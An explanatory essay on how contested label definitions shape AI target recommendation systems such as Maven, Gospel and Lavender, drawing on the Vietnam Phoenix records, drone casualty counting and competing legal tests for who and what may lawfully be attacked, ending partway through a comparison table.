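# How contested label definitions set the values of military target recommendation systems

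## What a target recommendation system does

A target recommendation system is software that proposes people or objects as possible military targets and leaves the decision to a human. It is one kind of AI decision support system. Armed forces use other kinds for logistics, maintenance and planning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes tools from before current AI that followed fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed, and always gave the same output for the same input. Newer tools extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

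The input is whatever data a military can collect, such as drone and satellite imagery, radar signals, intercepted calls, records of who phoned whom, and social media posts. The output is usually a list of buildings, vehicles or people, often with a score or rank for each entry and sometimes a suggested weapon. A human then accepts or rejects each entry.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) include some anti-radar missiles that have existed for decades in this category. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined software that Israel has used in Gaza and concluded that the tools are data processing systems rather than autonomous weapons, because a human separately makes and carries out the decision to attack.

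In practice, the human can play only a small part in the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software benefits the person deciding, when it may also weaken that person's judgment. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. They note that both can make the same mistake, but a nomination lets people hand the system part of the decision about who might die, and the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline an officer to accept it.

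### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Maven Smart System is the main American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects and people in surveillance footage. Palantir has since built it into a platform that merges many kinds of data on one map. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes how commanders can generate target lists by category, such as radar station, missile battery or senior commander, and rank the entries by strategic importance.

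By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That month the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a formal program of record, a status that brings steadier funding, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The number of users doubled during the war with Iran, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Not all of these users choose targets, since the platform also holds troop records and supply data. The Marine Corps widened access again on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to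 expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Pentagon has renamed the office that runs Maven the Super Intelligence Office, and in late November its spokespersons would not confirm who directs the program (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli target recommendation system for buildings and other physical objects. It draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and data about the movements of individuals and groups, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defense institute RUSI. The Israeli military has used Gospel since 2021 and describes its output as a suggestion that an analyst look more closely at certain objects.

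Lavender deals with people, and accounts of it conflict. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person is to be a militant, and that anyone above a set rating becomes a proposed target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the report as an illustration without vouching for it. Israel's military rejects the report in a statement last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). The military says Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence about "operatives in terror organizations", and that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because the database includes him.

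The two accounts disagree about how much the output influences decisions. The disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because the IDF also states that both tools work on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized, so on either account somebody has already decided what an operative is.

### Labels, features and scores

An email filter has the same parts. Staff at an email company collect several thousand old messages and mark each one "spam" or "not spam". The mark is a label, and a message together with its label is a training example. The rule the staff follow when marking messages is the label definition, and it involves a choice about what counts as spam. A newsletter from a shop where the customer once bought shoes is spam if the word means mail the recipient does not want, but not if it means fraud.

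The program then searches the examples for features, which are observable traits such as the number of links in a message or the age of the sender's address. It gives weight to the features that appear more often in spam. It combines them into a score for each new message, say from 0 to 100. Someone at the company chooses a threshold, such as 80, and every message that scores above it goes into the spam folder.

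A spam filter can put a genuine message in the spam folder, which is a false positive, or leave spam in the inbox, which is a false negative. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so whoever sets the threshold decides which mistake is worse.

There are also two ways to measure false positives, and they give very different numbers. Suppose a spam filter receives 900 genuine messages and 100 spam messages, and puts 100 messages in the spam folder, 10 of which are genuine. The false-positive rate is the share of all genuine messages that end up in the folder, which is 10 out of 900, or about 1 percent. The second measure is the share of messages in the folder that are genuine, which is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. Writers on targeting often use one phrase for both. Wolf defines his "rate of false positives" in the first sense but later illustrates it with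 two wrong entries in every ten proposed targets, which is the second.

### From a legal class to a person at an address

Wolf, a legal scholar, divides the use of such software into stages. He writes that the stages are a tool for analysis and do not describe how any state conducts its targeting. He does find rough counterparts for most of them in NATO and American doctrine.

The first step is legal qualification, the decision that forces may lawfully attack a certain person, object, or class of either, such as all active members of an armed group except those who are out of the fight. Military doctrine places this decision in the target development and validation phases. Some forces declare a group hostile, after which soldiers may attack any member they have positively identified. In Israel, according to the IDF, a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate defines who and what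 qualifies. It covers members of an organized armed group, people who take a direct part in hostilities, and objects that make an effective contribution to military action. Wolf sees few signs that any state wants AI to help with legal qualification, so the people who made this decision before the software arrived still make it.

The next choice is how to identify targets. Soldiers could judge people as they encounter them, analysts could work through files by hand, or software could propose names for analysts to check. Rules of engagement may guide this choice. If the slower method produces fewer mistakes, whoever picks the faster one accepts more risk to civilians in exchange for more targets per day. Wolf adds that software is not inherently less accurate.

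The choice of features determines how the method recognizes a member of the class. In doctrine, target selection standards and lists of target characteristics serve this purpose. A soldier may look for a uniform. Software that looks for fighters without uniforms may use phone and address records, which are proxy features, meaning signs of membership that do not in themselves make anyone a lawful target. In a system that learns, the training process picks many of the features based on examples that people have labeled. The threshold also affects who is recognized as a member, and Human Rights Watch reports that military officers set it for Lavender.

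The software then mechanically applies the features and the threshold to its data to classify it and propose targets. This corresponds roughly to the "find" and "fix" steps of American doctrine.

A human operator confirms or rejects each proposal. According to Wolf, the operator can either look at some of the underlying data and judge whether the proposal seems plausible, or check something the software has not used. In the +972 account of Lavender, the operator made one check of the second kind, whether the person was male. The IDF describes a far more demanding process in which a trained analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. Each of them applies an existing definition to a case.

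Identification and location come last. A list of names doesn't show where people are, so someone has to find each person and confirm that the person found is the one listed. Reports on the war in Gaza describe a separate tool for this, "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a listed person appears to have reached home. Errors at this stage are mistakes about which person or building is at a location, not about which category a target belongs to. Wolf cites the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO struck during the Kosovo war because it mistook the embassy for a different building. He suggests that existing doctrine does not separate identification from classification because a soldier who meets a possible target face to face usually needs only one of the two.

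The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage, since careless work at one can undo careful work at another. His scheme has no separate stage for deciding who or what a label covers, which a learning system requires. Legal qualification yields a phrase, such as "Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives". Before anyone can label a training example, somebody has to decide whether the phrase covers a man who left the group two years ago, or a woman who keeps its accounts. Objects raise the same problem. A White House count of the strikes on Iran, which Klare reports, lists 1,450 "industrial base targets", a category that may or may not include a plant that makes tires for both army trucks and farm trucks. An official who writes the definition decides such questions for every later case, and so does a technician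 who labels the first hundred examples without a definition.

### Specification error and classification error

A system makes a classification error when it puts a case in the wrong category under its own label definition. Wolf describes two ways this can happen. The software may malfunction and list a person who shows none of the chosen features, or it may work as designed and list someone who shows the features but does not belong to the class. Outdated records can also cause errors. According to a preliminary US military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that a building in Minab, Iran, once part of a base, had become a school.

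A specification error is a fault in the label definition itself. A system with this fault can match its labels perfectly and still pick out the wrong people or things. For example, one of Gospel's reported categories is "power targets". Human Rights Watch describes these as large civilian structures that forces attack to shock the population, and says the category is not an accepted concept in the law of war. Even if software correctly identified every power target in a city, that would not show that attacking any of them was lawful.

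Accuracy figures measure only how often a system applies its definitions correctly. Suppose a definition of "operative" covers everyone on an armed group's payroll, but the law protects the group's office staff from attack. The software lists 1,000 people. Checkers find that 950 are on the payroll and 50 are civilians with no tie to the group, so they report that the list is 95 percent correct. If 200 of the 950 are office staff, then 250 of the people listed, a quarter, may not lawfully be attacked, yet the checkers counted 200 of them as correct. Better data would reduce the 50 errors but not the number of office staff. It might even increase that number, because a program that gets better at finding everyone on the payroll also gets better at finding clerks.

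The best-known figure for Lavender has the same limit. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recounts +972's report that the Israeli military considered a misidentification rate of about 10 percent tolerable. Any such rate depends on who counts as an operative, and a narrower definition would produce a higher rate from the same list. To find the 200 clerks, someone would have to compare the list with a standard other than the label definition, such as a lawyer's judgment of each case.

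Few people can challenge the label definitions behind a target recommendation system. People on a target list do not know that the list exists, so they cannot complain about a mistake as a customer can after finding a letter from the bank in the spam folder. The operator sees a proposed name and perhaps some of the data behind it, but may never see the rule labelers used to decide whom to count. Anyone assessing such a system should therefore ask which value judgments its label definitions contain and who can see them.

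## How armed forces have classified people

Armed forces wrote label definitions for people decades before they used AI. Officials drew up codebooks and clerks filled in forms. Some of these records survive, so historians can see how the definitions worked in practice. Research on classification in civilian institutions, such as hospitals and census offices, helps explain the records.

### How categories drop out of sight

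Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classification systems as everyday working tools. Their cases include the international list of diseases, a catalog of nursing tasks, and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They define a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into so they can do some kind of work. In an ideal system, the boxes follow a consistent principle and every item fits exactly one box, but they found no working system that met these conditions. Someone therefore has to decide where unclear cases go, and each decision favors one point of view over another.

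These decisions become hard to see once the system is running. A committee argues over the categories, but later users see only the finished list on a form or in software, and any surviving record of the argument is in an archive. Users may then mistake a limit of the paperwork for a fact about the world. For example, Bowker and Star found that the first international list of diseases had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time.

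A uniform database can also hide a disagreement. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering medical data. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out, while the other considers it a routine procedure and includes it. Someone compiling statistics from their entries cannot tell that the clerks used different definitions. A list of suspected insurgents would have the same flaw if analysts in one district counted a farmer who sold rice to fighters and analysts in the next district did not.

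Much of the harm from classification falls on people who fit the categories poorly. Apartheid law divided South Africans into four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and study. Families of mixed descent could find that their official category contradicted how they had been living. Bowker and Star call this twisting of a life "torque." More than 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals.

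### The Vietnam suspect records

From 1968 to 1972, the Phoenix Program used American money and advisers to coordinate South Vietnam's campaign against the nonmilitary side of the communist insurgency. It targeted members and supporters who played an active role in the insurgents' political organizations, whom officials called the Viet Cong Infrastructure. Local intelligence centers kept files on suspects. Clerks trained with coding guidelines converted the files into standard entries, which the National Police put on punch cards and then on magnetic tape.

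*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyzes the surviving database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972. The database has up to 45 facts about each of 73,712 suspects, including the suspect's job. An official schema, the Greenbook, supplied 485 job codes, grouped into sections and then into three main branches. The sections included guerrilla units, but also youth associations, women's associations and a medical section. Officials also ranked positions, with class A for party members and people in leadership or command roles, and class B for trained volunteers.

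A medical worker and a guerrilla could therefore both appear in the database as suspects, each with an exact code. The codes' precision had no bearing on whether the government should have pursued the medical worker at all. Bowker and Star describe this with a phrase from two critics of psychiatric diagnosis, "the substitution of precision for validity." People can keep adding detail to a form without settling the dispute about what belongs on it.

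The surviving codebooks left out important details, so Douglass began with the gaps in the data. Nearly half of the cells were empty. He clustered the records by their gaps, which separated two kinds of record that the database mixed together. Analysts had entered about 35 percent of the suspects while they were still at large. Clerks had entered the other 65 percent after a "neutralization," the program's word for a killing, capture or defection, so most suspects' job codes went into the national database after the outcome. About half of the people neutralized had not been on any earlier blacklist.

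He next ranked the facts by how much each one revealed about the others. He trained a program to tell real records from scrambled ones, which it could do only by learning which facts go together. The suspect's fate ranked first and sex second. He then used a statistical method that compresses many categories into a few scales. Two scales captured 74 percent of the variation. One ran from low-priority suspects to those the government most wanted, and the other from defection through capture to death.

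Finally, he placed each section of the insurgency on these scales and grouped the sections that lay close together. The groups largely matched what the sections did. One group, whose members ran a high risk of death, included guerrilla units and military affairs sections. Another included youth and women's associations, medical work and food production. Couriers and supply workers, whom security forces mostly captured, formed another. The Greenbook put all these people under one heading, but the forces in the field treated them differently.

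One odd result is that the Liberation Farmers' Association was grouped with the guerrillas. Its members may have fought, or they may have lived where the fighting was worst, and the groupings alone don't show which.

Captures made up 45 percent of neutralizations, killings 31 percent and defections 24 percent. These totals don't fit the program's reputation as mainly a campaign of assassination. Half of the neutralizations involved class B positions. Security forces had killed 6 percent of the women in the database and captured 57 percent, compared with 25 and 22 percent of the men.

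Douglass treats the match between his groups and the sections' known functions as a check on the data. The match is good evidence that officials used the codes consistently, but much weaker evidence that a particular suspect held the job in his record, because the same government supplied both the job code and most of the other facts. He also notes that some of the dead may have been killed in ordinary battle and labeled members of the Viet Cong Infrastructure only afterward, when the program claimed credit for their deaths.

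### When "unknown" counts as "enemy"

Every classification system needs a category for cases that fit nowhere else. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists some common names for it, such as "none of the above," "not stated" and "don't know." One such category can hold people who refused to answer, people who misunderstood the question and people whose situation the designers never imagined. It can also hold rare but important cases. Star points out that the standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand puts the prime minister in a "not elsewhere classified" group because too few people hold the job.

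The Vietnam records have large catch-all categories. Party membership is unknown for 29,470 suspects, 40 percent of the total. For 7,249 people, the source that confirmed their identity is listed as "other." Clerks explained these entries on the back of the worksheet, but the explanations never reached the database, so the only record that covers the whole country lacks the evidence for these identifications.

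Marking a case "unknown" at least shows readers that information is missing. The designers of the disease list also spread "not elsewhere classified" entries across the whole system so that doubtful cases would not pile up under one disease. An armed force can instead file its unknown cases under a definite category.

*Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times article, described how the United States counted the people its drones had killed. According to several administration officials, it in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Counterterrorism officials defended this logic to the newspaper, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative, or in an area of known terrorist activity, were probably up to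 no good.

Three years later, *The Drone Papers* (The Intercept, 2015) published leaked military documents that described a similar practice in Afghanistan. One set covered a campaign in the northeast, where airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013. Only 35 were the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action," and the outlet's source said this label stood unless evidence emerged that a dead man had not been a fighter. The Pentagon declined to comment on classified documents.

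By then the White House had stated publicly, in a May 2013 fact sheet on its policy for such strikes, that men of military age may be noncombatants and that the government did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. This denied a rule without exceptions, but the newspaper had described a presumption that evidence could overturn. The fact sheet left open how officials classified a dead man about whom they knew nothing.

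How a force classifies unidentified men can determine the share of combatants it records. Suppose a strike kills eight men. Intelligence shows that two were fighters and one was a shopkeeper, but there is no information about the other five. If unknown men count as combatants, the official record shows seven combatants and one civilian. If they count as civilians, it shows two combatants and six civilians. The same strike is recorded as 88 percent combatants under the first rule and 25 percent under the second. An accurate record would list the five separately as unknown.

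The reported rule governed how officials counted the dead. It did not by itself authorize anyone to attack a man because of his age and sex, but it could still affect later decisions. Commanders who read that seven of eight dead were combatants have little reason to change how they choose targets. Anyone who later used the record to learn what combatants look like would be learning from five men about whom nobody knew anything. Katherine Chandler, writing for The Global Observatory, warns that assumptions about men's roles, held by operators or built into data, may lead a system to class civilian men as combatants. She is discussing autonomous weapons and extrapolates from civilian software because researchers have studied military systems much less.

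### How people respond to a category

People, unlike rocks, may change when they are reclassified. In his essay *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how experts define a kind of person, the people they describe adjust to the description, and the experts then have to revise it. He calls this the looping effect.

Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. Therapists encouraged patients to find more, talk shows spread the idea, and within a decade patients had an average of 17. Doctors then came to expect the higher number. Hacking also describes people who resist how they are classified, as gay men and women did when they took control of a category that doctors had treated as an illness.

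Military lists only partly fit this account. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) considers how the captains of the Persian king Darius may have sorted his subjects for administrative convenience. Some of those peoples might not have existed as peoples until officials classified, organized and taxed them, and a revolt could then strengthen the new identity. But Hacking sets such cases aside as "brute power" because he is interested in the sciences, so applying the looping effect to suspect lists extends his idea. Secrecy also weakens the loop, since people cannot adjust to a label they have never heard of.

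People can adjust to what they guess about how a force classifies them. Suppose a force treats men who travel at night in groups of trucks as likely insurgents. Insurgents who work this out will travel separately by day, while traders who don't know they are being watched will carry on as before. After a few months, most of the men who fit the definition will be traders, although nobody has changed it. This evasion differs from the deeper change Hacking describes, in which people come to see themselves through the category.

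In Vietnam, people could put themselves in one of the categories by defecting. The database lists 12,103 defectors, and many became "known" insurgents only because of what they said about themselves. Douglass traced one of them, To Van Xiem, a party member who worked in a provincial farmers' association and gave himself up in March 1971. He was not on any blacklist, and his confession was the proof of his identity. Douglass also argues that the program posed a credible risk to rebels who might otherwise have worked openly and to civilians who were thinking of joining. That is plausible, but the database lists only suspects, so it has no record of people who stayed away.

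A record can also reinforce itself while the people in it stay the same. In a 2024 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Bhila describe a hypothetical system that repeatedly flags people of a certain sex and appearance from one neighborhood. They warn that if nobody corrects the system, it may come to treat everyone who matches the description as a threat. In the looping effect, the definition needs an update because people change their behavior, but here an update based on the system's own output makes the problem worse.

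### Lists that grow and the meaning of "accuracy"

Xiem's interrogators produced a 30-page report that gave the names and details of 52 other people. A paper list like this grows slowly, because somebody has to question a witness and type up the names. Jutta Weber, a sociologist of technology, studies what happens when databases do this work. Her *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (2016) examines American lists such as the "disposition matrix," a database of terrorism suspects. Her related conference paper, *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, argues that the logic of databases and data mining encourages the production of possible future targets.

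The argument depends on how the databases work. Older databases have fixed columns, so their designers must decide in advance which facts matter, as the people who wrote the Vietnam forms did. The newer NoSQL databases that Weber discusses can store records with different structures, so analysts can add phone logs, travel records or photographs first and decide later what to look for. Data mining then searches the records for patterns and links. Each new source can connect people whom no earlier source connected, so the number of possible suspects tends to rise even if the number of insurgents does not. Suchman et al. describe the approach as "possibilistic," meaning that analysts look for people who might be a danger instead of starting from evidence of what someone has done.

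This explains why such lists tend to grow, but it does not prove that every list grows without limit. Storage technology makes it cheap to keep adding names, but officials decide whether to do so. They can set a strict standard for adding a name, delete old entries, or require a human to justify each one.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, questions the claim that AI makes targeting more accurate. "Accurate" can mean that a weapon hits close to where it was aimed, or that the person there was a proper target. Improvements in the first kind of accuracy are easy to measure but do nothing for the second. A missile that lands within a meter of the wrong man is accurate only in the first sense. According to Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War*, which summarizes her 2020 article, she concludes that automation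 compounds existing problems with the criteria for who counts as a threat.

In an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Suchman goes further, writing that automated data analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that already rely on discriminatory profiling. The argument is strong for a category such as "suspected militant," whose criteria are disputed, because faster software will apply doubtful criteria to more people. It is weaker for a category such as "missile launcher," on which observers mostly agree. Software that distinguished launchers from water trucks more reliably than a tired analyst could save lives. To support "can only," Suchman would need to compare the software with human analysts using the same criteria. The faulty criteria she identifies would also harm people if analysts applied them without computers.

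### Whether a written category is easier to check

Defenders of formal categories reply to these critics, with good reason, that a soldier who decides at a glance that a man is a fighter may be unable to explain why, and the next soldier may judge by something else. A lawyer can read a written category, and an auditor can count the people it covers, change one condition and count again.

The Vietnam records support this reply. In 2007 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them and found that the program was less likely to neutralize "confirmed" suspects, those identified by three separate sources or one irrefutable source, than unconfirmed ones. This suggested that the guilty were safer than the innocent. Douglass showed that the result came from a mistake in data conversion. The original system stored "confirmed" as a one or a zero. When someone moved the data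 to a modern format, blanks became "no," so all 48,074 neutralization records seemed to describe unconfirmed suspects. He could find this error four decades after the war because the records still existed, whereas nobody could check the soldiers' memories in a similar way.

But he could check only what the clerks had entered. Each job code depended on the judgment of an officer or informer, for example that a certain woman belonged to a women's association, and the reasoning behind that judgment was as unstated as any soldier's. Recording it as a number removed most signs of doubt. Outsiders could read the records only after the government had declassified them, which was too late to help anyone on the list.

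In the drone case, the White House published a definition under which a man of military age could be a noncombatant, but officials described a different practice to reporters. A lawyer who read only the definition would have found little to object to on that point and learned nothing about the practice. To find such a gap, an inspector needs to see individual decisions as well as the rule. Data mining is also hard to inspect, because a program that searches for unusual patterns may never use a category that anyone has written down.

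Bowker and Star recommend classifications that keep traces of how they were made. For a suspect list, this could mean recording who proposed each category, which alternatives they rejected, and how they settled the first doubtful cases. A historian can see from the Greenbook's list of sections that it included medical workers, but not who wanted them there or whether anyone objected. A court can ask a soldier why he fired, but it can question the person behind a database entry only if the entry includes a name and the evidence that person relied on.

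## Who and what may lawfully be attacked

Anyone who writes a label definition for "operative" or "military facility" has to start from the law of war, which limits whom and what a force may attack. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which nearly every state has joined, and two Additional Protocols of 1977. Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, and Protocol II covers some civil wars. The United States and Israel never joined Protocol I, but both accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law. These texts settle the easy cases, but they cover many of the people around an armed group vaguely or not at all, so two officials could write quite different definitions of "operative" and each cite good legal authority.

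### Combatants and civilians

In a war between states, soldiers are combatants. The enemy may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered, are prisoners, or are too badly hurt to fight. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives soldiers who are asleep or standing in line for a meal as examples of lawful targets. Medical staff and chaplains have special protection, but other soldiers, including cooks, may be attacked whatever their job.

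Protocol I defines civilians as everyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor has spontaneously taken up arms against an approaching invader. The category of civilians therefore shrinks whenever someone widens the definition of the armed forces.

Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." The treaties do not define "a direct part." Shooting at soldiers counts and paying taxes does not, but it is less clear whether building a bomb in a garage does.

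Membership is harder to determine in armed groups that do not belong to a state, because no law defines who is in them the way a state's own law defines who is in its army. Some people fight for an insurgent group full time, and others drive, cook, preach or collect money, sometimes because a relative asked or because refusing is dangerous. An early draft of Protocol II defined a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and organized armed groups, but it did not explain what makes someone a member. Negotiators dropped the article in a last-minute effort to simplify the text.

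### The Red Cross test

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to fill both gaps. It consulted 40 to 50 legal experts at each of five meetings between 2003 and 2008, and its legal adviser then wrote *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The guidance gives the ICRC's own reading of the law, which is not legally binding and differs on several points from the views of some of the experts.

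On this reading, an act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a specific operation that causes the harm in one step. And it must be designed to help one side of the conflict by hurting the other, which rules out ordinary crime.

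Most disputes concern the second condition. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not, although the truck is a lawful target and he may die when it is hit. Planting a roadside bomb counts, but assembling and storing it in a workshop does not, though the experts remained divided over bomb-makers. Melzer concedes that food, money and weapons production may be indispensable to the fighting, but he excludes them because they build up the capacity to do harm and someone else then does it.

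A person belongs to an organized armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function," a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. The role can be commanding or preparing attacks, and a trained recruit can have it before his first fight. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, even if they work for the group every day, unless their role also includes taking a direct part in hostilities.

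The two statuses also differ in how long they last. A member is a lawful target for as long as he keeps his combat function, even when he is at home in bed. A civilian who fights now and then is a lawful target only while he prepares an attack, travels to it, carries it out, and returns. Critics call this a "revolving door" because he can regain protection each time he returns. Melzer accepts the term but defends the result, arguing that nobody can reliably predict whether someone who has fought before will do so again.

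### The American test

The Department of Defense treats membership in a hostile group as grounds for attack, reasoning that members share the group's hostile intent and that commanders can send any of them to fight at any time, whatever they usually do. A person can belong to the group formally or functionally. Evidence of formal membership includes a rank, an oath or a name on a membership list. Because members often hide their ties, the department also accepts indirect signs, such as entering safehouses closed to outsiders or traveling along the group's secret routes.

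Someone can be a functional member without having joined. Signs include following the group's directions, fighting for it often, and performing tasks similar to "combat, combat support, or combat service support" in a state's army. Combat service support covers work such as supply and transport, so including it can count people as members whom the ICRC would leave out.

The department also rejects the revolving door. A civilian who fought once and will not do so again regains protection, but one who fights repeatedly remains a target between attacks. To judge whether an act counts as direct participation in hostilities, the department weighs several considerations together and does not require all three of the ICRC's conditions. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) compares the two approaches. They still agree on much. For example, both protect a worker in a munitions factory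 far from the fighting, although he may die in a lawful attack on the factory.

The choice of definition can decide whether a man who left an armed group two years ago may lawfully be attacked. The ICRC requires only a lasting break from the group and a return to civilian life, which he need not announce. Under the American manual, he must clearly show the opposing forces that he has left, for instance by joining a reconciliation program and swearing loyalty to the government, and the time since he left counts only alongside other signs. *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, an analysis on the legal website Just Security, points out that steps like joining a program or swearing loyalty may be impossible for someone who still lives under the group's rule.

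The same analysis generally supports the American approach but objects to its list of signs. Many of them come from court cases about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Governments may lawfully detain people whom they may not kill, and the judges in those cases largely deferred to the government. One court called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership, but in a town that an armed group governs, a traveler may have nowhere else to sleep.

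This matters for software because the manual puts the definition of membership next to possible evidence of it. A lawyer can treat a night in a guesthouse as one fact among many, but if a technician copies the list into instructions for labelers, they may treat the evidence as the definition and label everyone who stayed there an "operative."

### The Israeli Supreme Court's judgment

Two human rights organizations challenged Israel's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The government argued that these suspects were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. Israel's High Court rejected this argument in December 2006, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*. It held that the suspects were civilians and the army could target them only while they took a direct part in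 hostilities.

The reason was that the court classified the conflict as international, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court of Israel's *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*. Under the law of international armed conflict, fighters who do not belong to a state's side count as civilians.

The judges then read "for such time" broadly. They held that a man who has made an armed organization his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks has no protection during the short rests between them, because those rests count as preparation for the next attack. In practice this comes close to the ICRC's treatment of full-time fighters, but Melzer objects to the reasoning. He argues that continuous loss of protection should depend on membership, because stretching the idea of direct participation would also extend that loss to civilians who fight only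 occasionally.

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch ruled that people who plan an attack, decide on it or send the attacker take a direct part in hostilities, as does someone who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. Selling food to fighters, giving them general financial support and spreading their propaganda count as indirect participation. The judges gave no formula for the cases in between. They ruled that targeted killing is neither always forbidden nor always allowed, and that the army must examine each case beforehand and an independent body must investigate it afterward.

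The Israeli military's current targeting procedure treats membership and direct participation as separate grounds for attack, which is closer to the American structure than to the court's. The military's description of the procedure does not make clear whether a member has to fight to be targeted on the ground of membership.

### Refineries, power stations and other objects

Article 52 of Protocol I sets a two-part test for objects. First, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank does so by its nature, a mountain pass by its location, and a school by its use if troops move in. "Purpose" means the enemy's intended future use of the object. Second, destroying, capturing or disabling the object must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks the enemy has permanently abandoned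 may fail the second part, although a database could still correctly list it as a barracks.

Most governments, including the United States, accept this wording but disagree about what "military action" covers. American lawyers include objects that sustain a war economically as well as those that help to fight it. Their classic precedent is the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton, which the South sold to pay for weapons. The ICRC and many lawyers reply that this connection is too remote, because accepting it would make almost every taxable business a lawful target. Commentary in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection takes the stricter view that economic importance alone does not make civilian infrastructure a target.

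Whether an oil refinery may lawfully be attacked can depend on how its output is used. If it makes diesel for tanks, both camps will usually accept that it contributes to military action. If it only produces fuel for export and the profits buy rifles, the American reading allows an attack but the stricter one does not. The Department of Defense notes that armed forces have regarded oil facilities as military objectives, and cites the 1943 raids on Romania's Ploesti oil fields and NATO's 1999 campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged every refinery in Yugoslavia. In both cases the oil plainly served armies as well, so these precedents do not settle whether revenue alone would justify an attack.

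Many objects serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers call them dual-use, but the law has no separate category for them. If a power station passes both parts of the test, it is a military objective, and the attacker must then ask whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In June 1972 American aircraft bombed the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant in North Vietnam, which could supply three-quarters of the electricity that Hanoi's industry and defenses needed. They put twelve laser-guided bombs through the roof of the generator building and left the dam standing.

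Lawyers still dispute how much later harm, such as deaths in hospitals that lose power, an attacker must count. They also dispute whether a military office on one floor of an apartment building makes the whole building a military objective. Building a target database requires an answer to the second question, because someone has to decide whether each record stands for a floor, a building or a block.

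### Eight cases under three definitions

The table applies the tests to eight cases. In each case, the armed conflict is with a non-state group, and none of the people has surrendered, been wounded or fallen into enemy hands. "Unsettled" marks cells where the test gives no clear answer or governments dispute the result.

| Case | ICRC test | American test | Israeli court's test |
|---|---|---|---|
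| Full-time fighter | Lawful target at any time, because fighting is his continuous function | Lawful target at any time, as a member of the group | Lawful target, including during short rests in a chain of attacks |
| Part-time fighter who farms between raids | Target only during each raid, its preparation and the journeys, unless fighting has become his lasting role | Target between raids too, if they form a pattern | Unsettled: protected if he fought rarely and then stopped, but the court left the middle ground to case-by-case review |
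| Cook for the group | Protected, because meals do not directly cause harm | Unsettled: a cook inside the group does a support job that armies also have, but it is unclear whether a villager who supplies food counts | Probably protected, since selling food to fighters is an indirect part |
| Recruiter | Protected, unless he recruits for a specific planned attack | Unsettled: probably a target if he works under the group's command, but the manual does not name recruiters | Unsettled: those who send attackers take a direct part, but general recruitment is less clear |
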